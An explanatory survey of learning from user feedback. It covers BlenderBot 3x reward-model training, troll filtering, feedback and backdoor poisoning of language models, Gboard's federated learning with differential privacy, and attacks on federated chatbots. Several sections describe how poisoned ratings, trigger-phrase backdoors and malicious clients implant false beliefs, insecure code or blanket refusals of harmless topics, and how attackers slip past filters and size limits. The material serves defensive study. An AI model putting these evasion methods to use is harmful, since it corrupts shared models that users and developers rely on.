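The reward model's scores are partly circular, because the same model also determined which messages to encourage in training. If it rates a certain kind of bad reply as good, the chatbot learns to write more of them and its score rises. The second round adds to this problem, because the reward model also labels the newly trained chatbot's replies. That round raised the chatbot's score from the reward model by 4.1 points but the word overlap by only 0.3.

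When the group moved on to the full-size model, it found that the reward model had missed replies that repeated phrases or characters, or that lacked correct punctuation. The group added simple rules to catch these, and from then on used only labels that the reward model gave with more than 80% confidence.

Nie and colleagues later saw their reward model's score rise while users became less engaged. On users' conversations, the reward model scored one new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, but in a live A/B test the new version reduced active users' engagement with the characters by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testing, the reward model scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, which could have served as a warning. The developers now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a sign of trouble.

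### What people thought of BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues trained the full-size model in three rounds and had crowdworkers judge its replies. On a sample of 213 conversations, the crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original BlenderBot 3's replies good. This rose to 88.7% after one round, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. These ratings are much better evidence than the reward model's own score, but they are not completely independent of it, because the reward model had learned from crowdworkers doing the same task. A chatbot trained on its labels therefore had a good chance of pleasing them.

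In 957 conversations on the public demo, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages and 2.12% of the original's. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. If the two models had equal shares of the conversations, and these were as long as usual, that drop is about 13 messages, which could easily be chance. Users also marked slightly more of the new model's messages as nonsensical or repetitive, while crowdworkers found fewer of both. Overall, people seem to have preferred the retrained model, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

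### Safety in hostile conversations

The crowdworkers' comparison used only conversations that the group considered safe up to that point, so it did not test how the model responds to abuse. The group tested this on the smaller model, using four levels of increasingly adversarial conversation and a safety classifier to judge the replies. At the most adversarial level, the share of replies classified as safe fell from 64.2% for the baseline to 59.8% after training on the reward model's labels. It hardly changed at the other three levels.

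This happened even though the reward model had been trained on safety data. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons: the reward model's output depends on many things besides safety, and some of the replies it labelled good may have been unsafe. Users' ratings can cause the same problem, since Liu and colleagues found that users praised some replies that should have been refusals.

The group first applied the Cringe loss to unsafe replies. This raised safety on the hardest level only to 64.8%, and the reward model's score for the chatbot's replies fell from 90.4% to 71.3%. The model often became incoherent, probably because it had learned what to avoid but had too few examples of what to say instead.

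Next, the group replaced each unsafe reply in the training data with a stock sentence describing the subject as sensitive and suggesting a different one. Safety on the hardest level rose to 99.4%, but the model also used the sentence in harmless conversations, and the reward model's score fell to 39.7%. Varying the wording and naming the topic in the sentence brought the score back to 87.7%. The group then added examples of stock replies in harmless conversations and used the Cringe loss to discourage them. The resulting model had a safety rate of 99.6% on the hardest level, and its reward model score was 90.4%, the same as before the safety training.

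Ratings of good and bad replies didn't teach the model when to change the subject. That required separate examples of conversations where it should and conversations where it shouldn't. The near-perfect safety rates were measured with the same classifier that had picked out the unsafe replies for training, and a classifier can easily recognise a stock refusal as safe. The results provide little evidence about whether users would find these replies helpful.

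The group also retrained the safety classifier, which checks the chatbot's replies in the public demo and replaces unsafe ones with a stock message. On data from the demo, its score for detecting unsafe messages rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old classifier was bound to do badly on this test, because the unsafe replies in the data were ones it had already let through. On one standard public test, a set of adversarial messages, the score fell from 86 to 79, although Xu and colleagues say performance on the standard tests was unaffected.

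Meta's researchers say they used the new classifier to label training data for the full-size BlenderBot 3x, and discarded liked replies from users who had written unsafe messages. They don't report testing the full-size model on the four levels of adversarial conversation. In the public demo, users flagged 0.07% of its messages as inappropriate, compared with 0.15% for the original BlenderBot 3 running with the same new classifier, a difference of only about five messages. The claim that BlenderBot 3x is safer in difficult conversations therefore rests mainly on automated tests of the smaller model.

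## Filtering out malicious and careless contributors

Some people who rate a chatbot's answers click without reading, and a few give false ratings on purpose. A company can't check every rating by hand, so filters flag ratings that differ from a model's predictions or from other people's ratings. This catches many careless users and clumsy trolls. It is much less effective against someone who lies about a single subject, and it can discard ratings from honest people with unusual opinions.

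### Trolls and helpers in SafetyMix

Some of the Meta researchers behind BlenderBot 3 built a test for such filters, called SafetyMix. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, took messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled safe or unsafe. They divided the messages among simulated users, about ten each, and changed some of the labels to imitate trolls. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly. The other half were trolls of one type:

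- Ordinary trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time.
- Master trolls do the same, but with messages that are hard to classify, such as insults without swear words.
- Lazy trolls pick a label at random 80% of the time.
- Safe trolls call everything safe, and unsafe trolls call everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and label them all safe.

The researchers trained a classifier with 128 million weights on 200 of these messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. They gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight in the error rate, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were ordinary trolls.

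To find the trolls' labels, Ju and colleagues used cross-validation, which compares each label with a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. In their published code, they split the training data into three parts, train a model on two of them and use it to predict the labels in the third, repeating this until every label has a prediction. The models also learn from the trolls' labels, but if half the users get 80% of their labels wrong, 60% of all labels are still right, so the predictions are usually better than the trolls' labels.

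### One user's ten labels

Suppose a troll has labelled ten messages, eight of them wrongly. The model's predictions differ from six of the wrong labels and match the troll's other four labels. A filter that removes single examples drops the six and keeps the other four, two of which are wrong. A filter that removes whole users needs a limit, such as removing any user when more than half of their labels differ from the predictions. With that limit, the filter drops all ten labels, including the two correct ones.

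If the troll had mislabelled only four of the ten messages and the model had flagged three of those, the user-level filter would keep all ten labels, including the four wrong ones, because three out of ten is under the limit. The combined method removes users over the limit and then removes suspicious examples from everyone else. It would keep seven of this troll's labels, one of them wrong.

One disagreement with the model is weak evidence that a user is a troll, so it helps to check the user's whole record. If the model is right 80% of the time, it will disagree with 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of an ordinary troll's. If its mistakes are independent, it will disagree with more than half of ten labels for about 0.6% of helpers and 81% of trolls.

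The table gives the error rates that Ju and colleagues measured for some of these methods.

| Method | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Score each example partly by its user's record | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
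| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined method came within four points of perfect removal. Removing whole users did worse than removing single examples, probably because it also discarded correct labels that were needed in a training set of only 200 messages. Even perfect removal left an error rate of 8%, twice that of the all-helper group, because it discarded much of the data.

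The method in the fifth row is gentler. It gives each example the score

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

where f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets how much the example itself counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and the filter removes anything that scores below 0.5. A label with f = 0.6 stays if the user's other labels average 0.9, because its score is 0.75. If they average 0.3, its score is 0.45 and the filter removes it.

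When all the users were helpers, the methods that remove examples or users outright raised the error rate from 4% to 5% or 6%, because they discarded some correct labels. When there were ordinary trolls, only 54% of the data the combined method removed came from them.

### When filtering makes things worse

Every filter tested against gaslight trolls raised the error rate, from 21% without filtering to between 28% and 38%. The best method keeps all the data and blends each user's label with the model's own prediction during training, but it only matched the unfiltered 21%.

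Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse. The model had therefore learned from the trolls that such messages were safe, and its predictions agreed with their labels. Removing individual examples caught only 12% of the troll data, and 71% of what was removed was not troll data. A filter like this can remove helpers' correct "unsafe" labels and increase the trolls' share of the data.

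It is harder to explain why removing whole users gave the worst error rate of all, even though it found 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples without removing any from helpers. The detection figures come from the best-performing models, while the error rates are averages over ten runs, so the two sets of figures may not describe the same filters.

SafetyMix is an artificial test in which half the users are trolls and there is very little training data. The group also tried its methods on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Considering each user's other messages again helped to identify bad ones, but this tested the detection of rude or poor messages, not false ratings. When Meta filtered BlenderBot 3 users' actual ratings, its reward model improved only slightly. User-level filters also need several ratings from each person, and most BlenderBot 3 users never rated anything.

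### Poisoning a model with ratings

The trolls in SafetyMix could write a message and label it. A chatbot's users normally rate text the model has written, which seems to give them less opportunity to do harm. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this limits feedback poisoning, in which someone gives feedback chosen to teach the shared model something false or harmful.

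The attacker has an ordinary account and can write prompts and rate replies, but can't write the replies or touch the training data. So the attacker has to get the model to produce a false statement some of the time, then give that reply a thumbs-up. The researchers simulated the records such a user would leave, mixed 200 of these poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones, and used them to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. They trained it mainly with KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad, and checked the results on a second model of the same size.

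One set of poisoned examples described certain invented animals as real. Before training, the model chose the false answer to two-option questions about these animals 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time with the weaker version of the attack and 65% with the stronger one. Random guessing would give the false answer half the time, so the weaker attack reduced the model's accuracy to about chance, and only the stronger one made it favor the false claim.

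With fake financial news, the share of false choices rose from 34% to about 81%. A third attack taught the model to write code that skips a security check, and 60% of the trained model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks had this flaw. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who relied only on such a test would not have noticed the attacks.

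### How far the attack goes

The invented facts mostly did not appear when the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model still answered as it had before the attack. False claims appeared only when the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and then in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do, such as writing careless code, than to teach it a new fact.

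The attack was also weaker under DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. The model chose the false answer to 11% of multiple-choice questions and made false claims in 5% of open-ended answers. The researchers call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. They kept the share of poisoned data the same, so the difference probably comes from the training method or its settings.

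The study shows that ratings alone can teach a harmful behavior to a small model trained directly on them, but it didn't test any commercial system. Companies may filter feedback, mix it with paid labels or use it only to train a reward model, and any of these could weaken the attack. We can't tell from the study how many ratings someone would need to do the same to ChatGPT. The researchers said they had contacted major providers about the problem.

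### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

Even with millions of users, a company may not be able to rely on honest feedback to drown out a few liars. Hillel and colleagues found that adding honest feedback helped surprisingly little. In their main experiment, with 200 fake-news examples among 1,800 ordinary ones, the model chose the false answer about 81% of the time. With 100 among 10,000, it still did so 73% of the time, though the poisoned share had fallen from 10% to 1%.

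Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, planting documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 for every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. In a separate experiment, they taught an already trained model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

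Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If training goes through the data once, in batches of B examples, each example takes part in one step and has a weight of 1/B in it. If p poisoned examples all call for the same change d, their total effect is roughly

total push = η × (p / B) × d

where η is the learning rate. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula. Adding more of them makes the poisoned ones rarer in each batch but also adds more batches. As with any coordinated group, only opposing feedback weakens the push, and ordinary users don't rate answers about imaginary animals.

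The formula doesn't account for training after the last poisoned example. When Souly and colleagues kept training on clean text, one of their planted behaviours slowly faded. Their attacks also relied on trigger phrases and text the attacker had written, which give more control than a rating does.

By contrast, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false preferences to a fixed dataset may need many of them to mislead training. These findings may be compatible, because changing a model's general behavior should take more data than changing its answers on one obscure subject. A company should still count suspicious ratings on each subject as well as measure their share of the total. OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per user for InstructGPT would have let through all the poisoned examples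 in the main MIT experiment, even if they had come from one account.

### Which filters would catch a poisoner

A filter like the ones in SafetyMix could catch this attacker if its model could identify the claims as false. But if the filter splits the data at random, a user with 200 poisoned examples has about 133 of them in the two parts that train the model, so the model may learn the false claims before it checks the rest. Keeping each user's data in the same part would prevent this, unless the attacker used several accounts.

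The limit on disagreements is also easy to get around. An attacker who gives 200 honest ratings and 100 false ones has lied in only a third of them, which is under the limit of half in the earlier example, even if the model wrongly flags a few of the honest ratings. The combined method would then have to find the false ratings one by one.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a filter for products that show users two answers and ask which is better. The developer secretly generates one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. In their formula, the chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

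1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win with careful judges. Here η stands for the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. If μ is 0.74, a careful user should pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50 and a random clicker about 25 times. With only ten comparisons the expected counts are about 7 and 5, too close to tell most people apart.

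Cai and Li tested a filter for inattentive users on 400 simulated users who each compared 50 pairs of answers. Keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points, but the filter didn't help when both answers in a pair came from the same model. The test included careless users but no malicious ones. A user who judged carefully on every subject but one would still look like an excellent contributor.

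Several newer methods learn how far to trust each person or comparison while the model trains. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of 227 real annotators and gave less weight to those whose labels kept conflicting with what the model had learned. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for each rater, so that even a person who always lies provides useful information. It tested the method on simulated robots, not chatbots.

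These methods work only if most of the feedback is reliable. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the ratings alone can't show which of two opposing groups is lying, and that their method treats the larger group as honest. That is reasonable for a dataset as a whole, but if only the attacker rates answers about some subject, the attacker is the majority there. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes defences against deliberate attacks on stored preference data as a gap in the research, and proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of reversed labels.

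Screening the text instead of the rater doesn't solve the problem either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, then tried to find them with several anomaly detectors and an AI judge. The most promising detector missed most of the poisoned examples. That attack aimed to extract private data, so other kinds of poisoning may be easier or harder to spot.

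A developer can also leave out ratings of answers that mostly repeat the user's own words. This should remove many attempts to teach the model an invented fact, with few drawbacks, because the attacker has to put that fact in the prompt for the model to produce it. It would not stop the insecure-code attack, since the model can already write insecure code. To stop that attack, the developer would need to have people or software check highly rated answers on sensitive subjects before training on them. Checking ratings doesn't prevent a user whose own device computes the weight changes from sending back false ones.

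### The cost to honest minorities

All these filters treat disagreement as a warning sign, but honest people also disagree. Suppose 15% of users find a certain kind of joke offensive. A model trained mostly on other people's labels will predict that the jokes are fine. If a user from this minority labels six such jokes as offensive in a set of ten messages, the user-level rule removes all ten labels, including the four that nobody would dispute. The next model is then trained on labels from even fewer people like this user, and its predictions differ more from theirs. Ju and colleagues did not test what happens over repeated rounds.

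Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured how often this kind of mistake happens. They used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, one containing ratings of harmful language and the other crowdworkers' opinions about their jobs. They ranked the annotators with three common reliability measures and removed the lowest-scoring ones. On the opinion survey, no measure classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. The filters worked best when they removed fewer than about 5% of annotators, although 15% to 19% were spammers. When they removed more, the average of the remaining answers moved further from the honest annotators' answers.

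The filters failed partly because they were built on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most real spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to pick the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always chooses the most popular answer agrees with other people more often than a thoughtful person with unusual views does. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also checking how long people take and including test questions with known answers. Cai and Li note that a chatbot can't include test questions, because users decide what to ask. Response times are easier to record. The study of these filters covers only two datasets, because very few researchers keep their spammers' answers.

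Some methods try to separate bad judgement from a different point of view. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, lets volunteers rate short notes that other users attach to posts. Its algorithm already accounts for raters' political leanings when it estimates a note's quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add a number for each rater:

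rating = average + rater's leniency + (rater's sensitivity × note's quality) + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

A person whose ratings depend only on politics gets a sensitivity near zero and has little influence on the quality estimate, while someone with equally strong politics whose ratings also depend on a note's quality keeps their influence. On 45 million real ratings, the new method matched the old one's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. Simulated groups of coordinated attackers also moved its estimates much less than they moved the old method's.

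That data contained about 120 ratings per note, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so there is no other rating to compare with that reader's. A company could show a sample of answers to several people, but it would be paying for some of the labelling that user feedback was meant to replace.

Another approach allows different groups to have different correct answers. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate label for each group and scores each person's reliability against their own group's label. In simulations with a 20% minority, its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one right answer. But the developer has to know or guess which group each user belongs to, and needs enough ratings from the minority. The developer also has to decide what a single shared model should output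 when the groups disagree.

Another clue is whether a person's answers are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to people whose answers change when a question is repeated or reworded. This protects someone with an unusual but stable opinion, but it also protects a determined poisoner, who will give the same dishonest answer every time.

A developer often can't tell from ratings alone whether a user who keeps disagreeing with the majority is sincere or lying, but the subject of the rating can help. If a rating rewards a false claim or insecure code, somebody can check the answer and discard the rating, whoever gave it. If users disagree about humour, tone or politics, there may be nothing to check, and the developer has much less reason to remove people for being in the minority.

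## Combining updates computed on users' devices

All these checks require the developer to see what users contributed. People who use a phone keyboard have good reason to object, since their typing includes private messages and medical questions. Federated learning avoids collecting the text by moving the training to the phones. Each device computes a change to the shared model from its own data and sends only that change to a server, which combines it with the changes from thousands of other devices. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) date the technique to about 2016 and describe systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google has published the most detail about Gboard, its phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations.

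### One round of training

Gboard uses small language models to suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank possible corrections. Training on users' own messages made BlenderBot 3 worse, but it suits a keyboard, which is supposed to predict what people will type. The next word a person types is the correct answer, so nobody has to rate the model's predictions.

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how phones train a shared model in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current checkpoint to a sample of available phones, which normally have to be charging and on Wi-Fi. Each phone trains its copy of the model on its own stored text, then returns the difference between the trained copy and the original checkpoint. The server averages these differences, adds the average to the checkpoint and starts the next round with another sample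 of phones. After enough rounds, engineers test the final checkpoint and release it.

The standard way to combine the results is federated averaging:

new weights = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K

Here K is the number of phones, θ₁ is the first phone's weights after training, and p₁ is that phone's share of the training examples in the round. Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and training moves one of the model's weights from 0.50 to 0.60 on the first phone, 0.40 on the second and 0.55 on the third. The new value is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.51. This is the same weighted sum as in other pooled learning, except that each phone can take several training steps before sending its weights, which reduces communication.

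Gboard's current method gives equal weight to each phone's update in a round. Someone who types all day can still have more influence than an occasional user, because more text can produce a larger update, up to a fixed limit.

### Gboard's models

Google trains a separate Gboard model for each language and country. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, report on more than 20 of these models. Each has between 2.4 and 6.4 million weights, about a thousandth the size of a small chatbot model. They first trained the models on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training on phones. They then ran between 430 and 3,600 rounds, with about 6,500 phones in each round.

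The number of phones available for training ranged from an estimated 830,000 for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil. A phone that took part had to wait between two and six days before taking part again, so no phone contributed to a model more than eight times.

In live A/B tests, German users picked the new model's suggestions 8.3% more often than those of an older system based on counts of word sequences. In US English, where the old model was already a neural network, but one trained without formal privacy protection, users picked suggestions 0.4% less often, but the suggestions matched what people typed 0.1% more often. By Google's own figures, then, adding privacy protection reduced quality very little.

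### What protects a user's privacy

What people type can leak even if the text never leaves their phones. Someone who examines a phone's update may be able to infer what its owner typed, and a finished model can memorise a rare phrase and suggest it to other users.

Secure aggregation addresses the first risk by letting the server add up the updates without being able to read any single one. In a common version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. If the true values are 3 and 5 and the secret number is 40, the phones send 43 and −35. Neither number reveals a true value, but the sum is still 8. This protects users from a curious operator as long as the server follows the protocol, but it doesn't prevent the finished model from memorising their data.

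Only two of the language models that Xu and colleagues describe used secure aggregation, which slowed training noticeably. For the others, users had to rely on Google's internal access controls and its policy of combining updates immediately without logging them.

Clipping limits how far one phone can move the model. The size of an update, called its norm, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the changes in it. If the norm is over the limit, software on the phone scales the whole update down until its norm equals the limit. With a limit of 5, for example, the software would divide every change in an update with a norm of 20 by 4.

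Differential privacy deals with memorisation. It combines clipping with random noise, which hides most of the influence that one phone still has. The guarantee compares training with and without one device's data. For any possible result of training,

P(result with the device) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. This protects users from anyone who studies the finished model, including people who extract it from a phone.

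Leaving aside δ, one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times more likely with an ε of 1, and about 8,000 times more likely with an ε of 9. Gboard's 2023 models for ranking corrections had ε values between 5.1 and 9.6. In 2024, Daly and colleagues reported values from 0.99 to 13.7 for more than 30 Gboard models. These limits are for the worst case, and a real attacker would probably learn much less, but for some models the formal guarantee on its own is weak. Users also had to trust Google's server to add the noise, because outsiders couldn't check what it ran.

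### What one phone and 65 phones can do

Gboard's 2023 models used a clip norm of 5 and a noise multiplier of 7. The multiplier means that the noise in the sum of the updates has a standard deviation of 7 × 5 = 35 in any one direction, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to the weights. In a round of 6,500 phones:

- One phone can move the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008.
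- The noise in any one direction is typically 35/6,500, or about 0.005.
- If 65 phones push the same way, they can move the average by 65 × 5/6,500, or 0.05.

A single phone's push is a seventh of the typical noise, so it is very hard to detect. The 65 phones are only 1% of the phones in the round, but their combined push is about nine times the noise. As in other pooled learning, updates that point in the same direction add up, whether they come from people typing a new phrase or from trolls.

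The example simplifies how Gboard adds noise. The deployed algorithm, DP-FTRL, adds noise to the running total of updates from all rounds so far, rather than fresh noise to each round's average. The noise builds up more slowly over many rounds, which also helps a group whose updates keep moving the model in the same direction.

The formal guarantee also weakens for groups. Google usually reports privacy with a measure called zCDP, where smaller values mean stronger privacy, and the bound for a group of ten devices is a hundred times looser than for one. Privacy protection therefore limits one person's influence on the model but does not stop a coordinated group.

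### Larger models and sealed servers

Modern chatbots are too large to train on phones. In 2024, Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for training on phones at about 10 to 20 million weights. Gboard now also uses large language models, for example to proofread messages, so Google has looked for indirect ways to adapt them to how people type.

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes the use of synthetic data, which is text a model writes to resemble what users type. Google used large models trained on public data to turn web articles into phone conversations or to invent chats between family members. Small keyboard models first trained on this text predicted the next word 22.8% more accurately, in relative terms, than models first trained on ordinary web text. Further training on real users' typing still significantly improved the models that had started with synthetic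 text.

In early work on the proofreading model, Google used small federated models to help score synthetic examples by how closely they resembled real typing, then gave higher-scoring examples more weight when training the large model. Users' typing can therefore influence a large model that never trains on their text. By July 2025, all of Gboard's production language models that trained on user data used federated learning and differential privacy.

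In September 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues) described a Google system that had moved training from phones to servers. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it, and the server can decrypt it only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the machine whose contents the operator can't read. Each upload lists the programs that may process it, and a key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Google publishes the programs' code, so outsiders can check that the programs clip the updates and add the noise. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes Google's earlier use of sealed servers to study how people use its Recorder app.

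The new system reaches more people. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point during 38 days. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. In an English A/B test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model did about as well as the old one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. The new model trained in three weeks instead of two months, and its zCDP value was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the old model.

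These are clear improvements, but users' text now leaves their phones, which the original definition of federated learning ruled out. Google proposed a new definition in 2024 that requires control over how data is used but lets the data leave the device. The sealed hardware also has known security weaknesses. So far, Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million weights.

### Hidden updates are hard to check

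The filters for dishonest ratings compare each contribution with a prediction or with the same user's other contributions. A server that uses secure aggregation can't make either comparison, because it can read only the sum of the updates. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) points out that hiding individual updates therefore also hides poisoned ones. Secure aggregation also makes clipping hard to enforce. In Gboard's older system, the phone clips its own update, and if a modified phone skipped that step, the server couldn't measure the update's size.

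A partial solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a phone prove that its hidden update is within the size limit without revealing anything else about it. *Armadillo* (2025), which describes a system for checking hidden updates, cites an experiment in which attackers enlarged their updates to gain influence. A limit that 90% of honest updates would meet almost stopped them. But more sophisticated attacks can get around size limits, as *Armadillo* acknowledges, because an update of ordinary size can still teach the model something false.

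Google's sealed servers reduce this conflict. Because the server computes the updates, a modified phone can no longer skip the clipping or send arbitrary updates, and can only supply false text. A program inside the sealed hardware could also, in principle, look for suspicious contributions without showing them to anyone. The system can process each user's data separately, but Daly and colleagues do not describe using this capability to detect abuse.

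### Attacks on federated chatbots

Researchers have also simulated attacks by malicious participants on a shared chatbot. The participants, called clients, train the model together, usually by adjusting a small adapter. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), some clients trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which cut the shared model's safety score by as much as 70%. Six existing defences recovered at most 4 percentage points, probably because learning to answer a harmful request in detail changes the weights in much the same way as learning to answer a harmless one.

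Ye and colleagues therefore repaired the combined model instead of trying to find the attackers. After combining the updates, the server briefly trained the model on safe answers to harmful requests, along with ordinary helpful answers. This raised safety by up to 69 points. The server doesn't need to see any individual update, so the method works with secure aggregation. But it repairs only the kinds of behaviour the developer has thought to include in the examples.

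A subtler attack makes a model refuse harmless questions about a chosen subject, such as a political party. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) found that when 10% of clients were malicious, the shared model refused about 59% to 66% of questions on the chosen subjects. With two malicious clients out of ten, it refused more than 90%, even with any one of four defences in place. The model stayed about as helpful on other subjects. The researchers think the attack is hard to detect because a model that already refuses some questions needs only a small change to refuse more often.

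Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, propose examining each client's update for signs of an attack. They first train a simple classifier on updates from simulated honest and malicious clients. During the real training, the classifier estimates how likely each update is to be malicious, and the server turns this into a trust score w between 0 and 1. A client's share of the combined update is then

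nᵢwᵢ / (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_Kw_K)

where nᵢ is the number of examples that client i trained on. If three clients have equal amounts of data and trust scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the suspicious one's share falls from 33% to about 5%. If the average trust score in a round is below 0.2, the server ignores the whole round.

The main test simulated ten clients, three of them malicious, and used three clients chosen at random in each round. At least one attacker therefore took part in about 71% of rounds, and attackers were in the majority in about 18%. The table gives safety scores out of 100 for a model with 8 billion weights, in one of the four combinations of honest and harmful data that Tao and colleagues tried. Multi-Krum is an older defence that keeps only the updates most similar to one another.

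| Malicious clients | How the server combined updates | Pattern-matching test | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain averaging | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| 30% | Plain averaging | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| 30% | Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 20.6 |
| 30% | Safe-FedLLM, best version | 91.9 | 77.1 |

Safe-FedLLM restored safety almost completely, and it did about as well when half the clients were malicious. But Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on other examples from the same collections that supplied the attackers' data, so these results are weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. The classifier also needs retraining for each new model and relies on all clients starting their adapters from the same random numbers. In the best version, each client computes an extra update just for the check. A client that controlled its own software could compute that update from harmless data and send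 a poisoned one for the real training.

Safe-FedLLM has to examine individual updates, so it can't work with ordinary secure aggregation. An operator would have to expose those updates to the server or run its classifier inside sealed hardware.

Another recent defence, *FedLNS* (2026), also assumes many attackers, from 10% to 40% of clients. The paper measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model's predictions leave for the next word. With 40% malicious clients, perplexity rose by 3% under FedLNS, 28% under plain averaging and 48% with a limit on update size. But perplexity was already about 1,250 with no attackers, which is very poor for a language model, so it is unclear whether the result applies to a usable one.

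### How many malicious devices are realistic

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that such large shares are unrealistic for phones. Controlling 25% of Gboard's installations would take 250 million devices. An attacker would have to buy or hack the phones, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software. Anyone able to do that could make more money from bank fraud. The paper puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% of devices for attackers who only supply false data, and 0.01% for those who break into phones and alter the updates directly.

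They tested attacks of this size on image and shopping data. With plain averaging, false data from 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Altered updates from 0.01% of clients lowered it by between 4 and 10 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of plain averaging as highly robust. With simple defences such as a limit on update size, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of clients were malicious.

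This is a strong argument against applying the chatbot results to Gboard. A setup with ten clients is more like a group of hospitals or banks training a model together, where one malicious member is 10% of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues think attacks are unlikely there too, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

But two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, and it considers only attacks meant to make a model worse at everything. An attacker who wants to change what the model does on one subject may need fewer devices, as with poisoning through ratings. Google also trains a separate model for each language and country, so a percentage of a billion installations overstates the number of devices an attacker needs. For Spanish in Spain, 0.01% of the available phones is only about 420.

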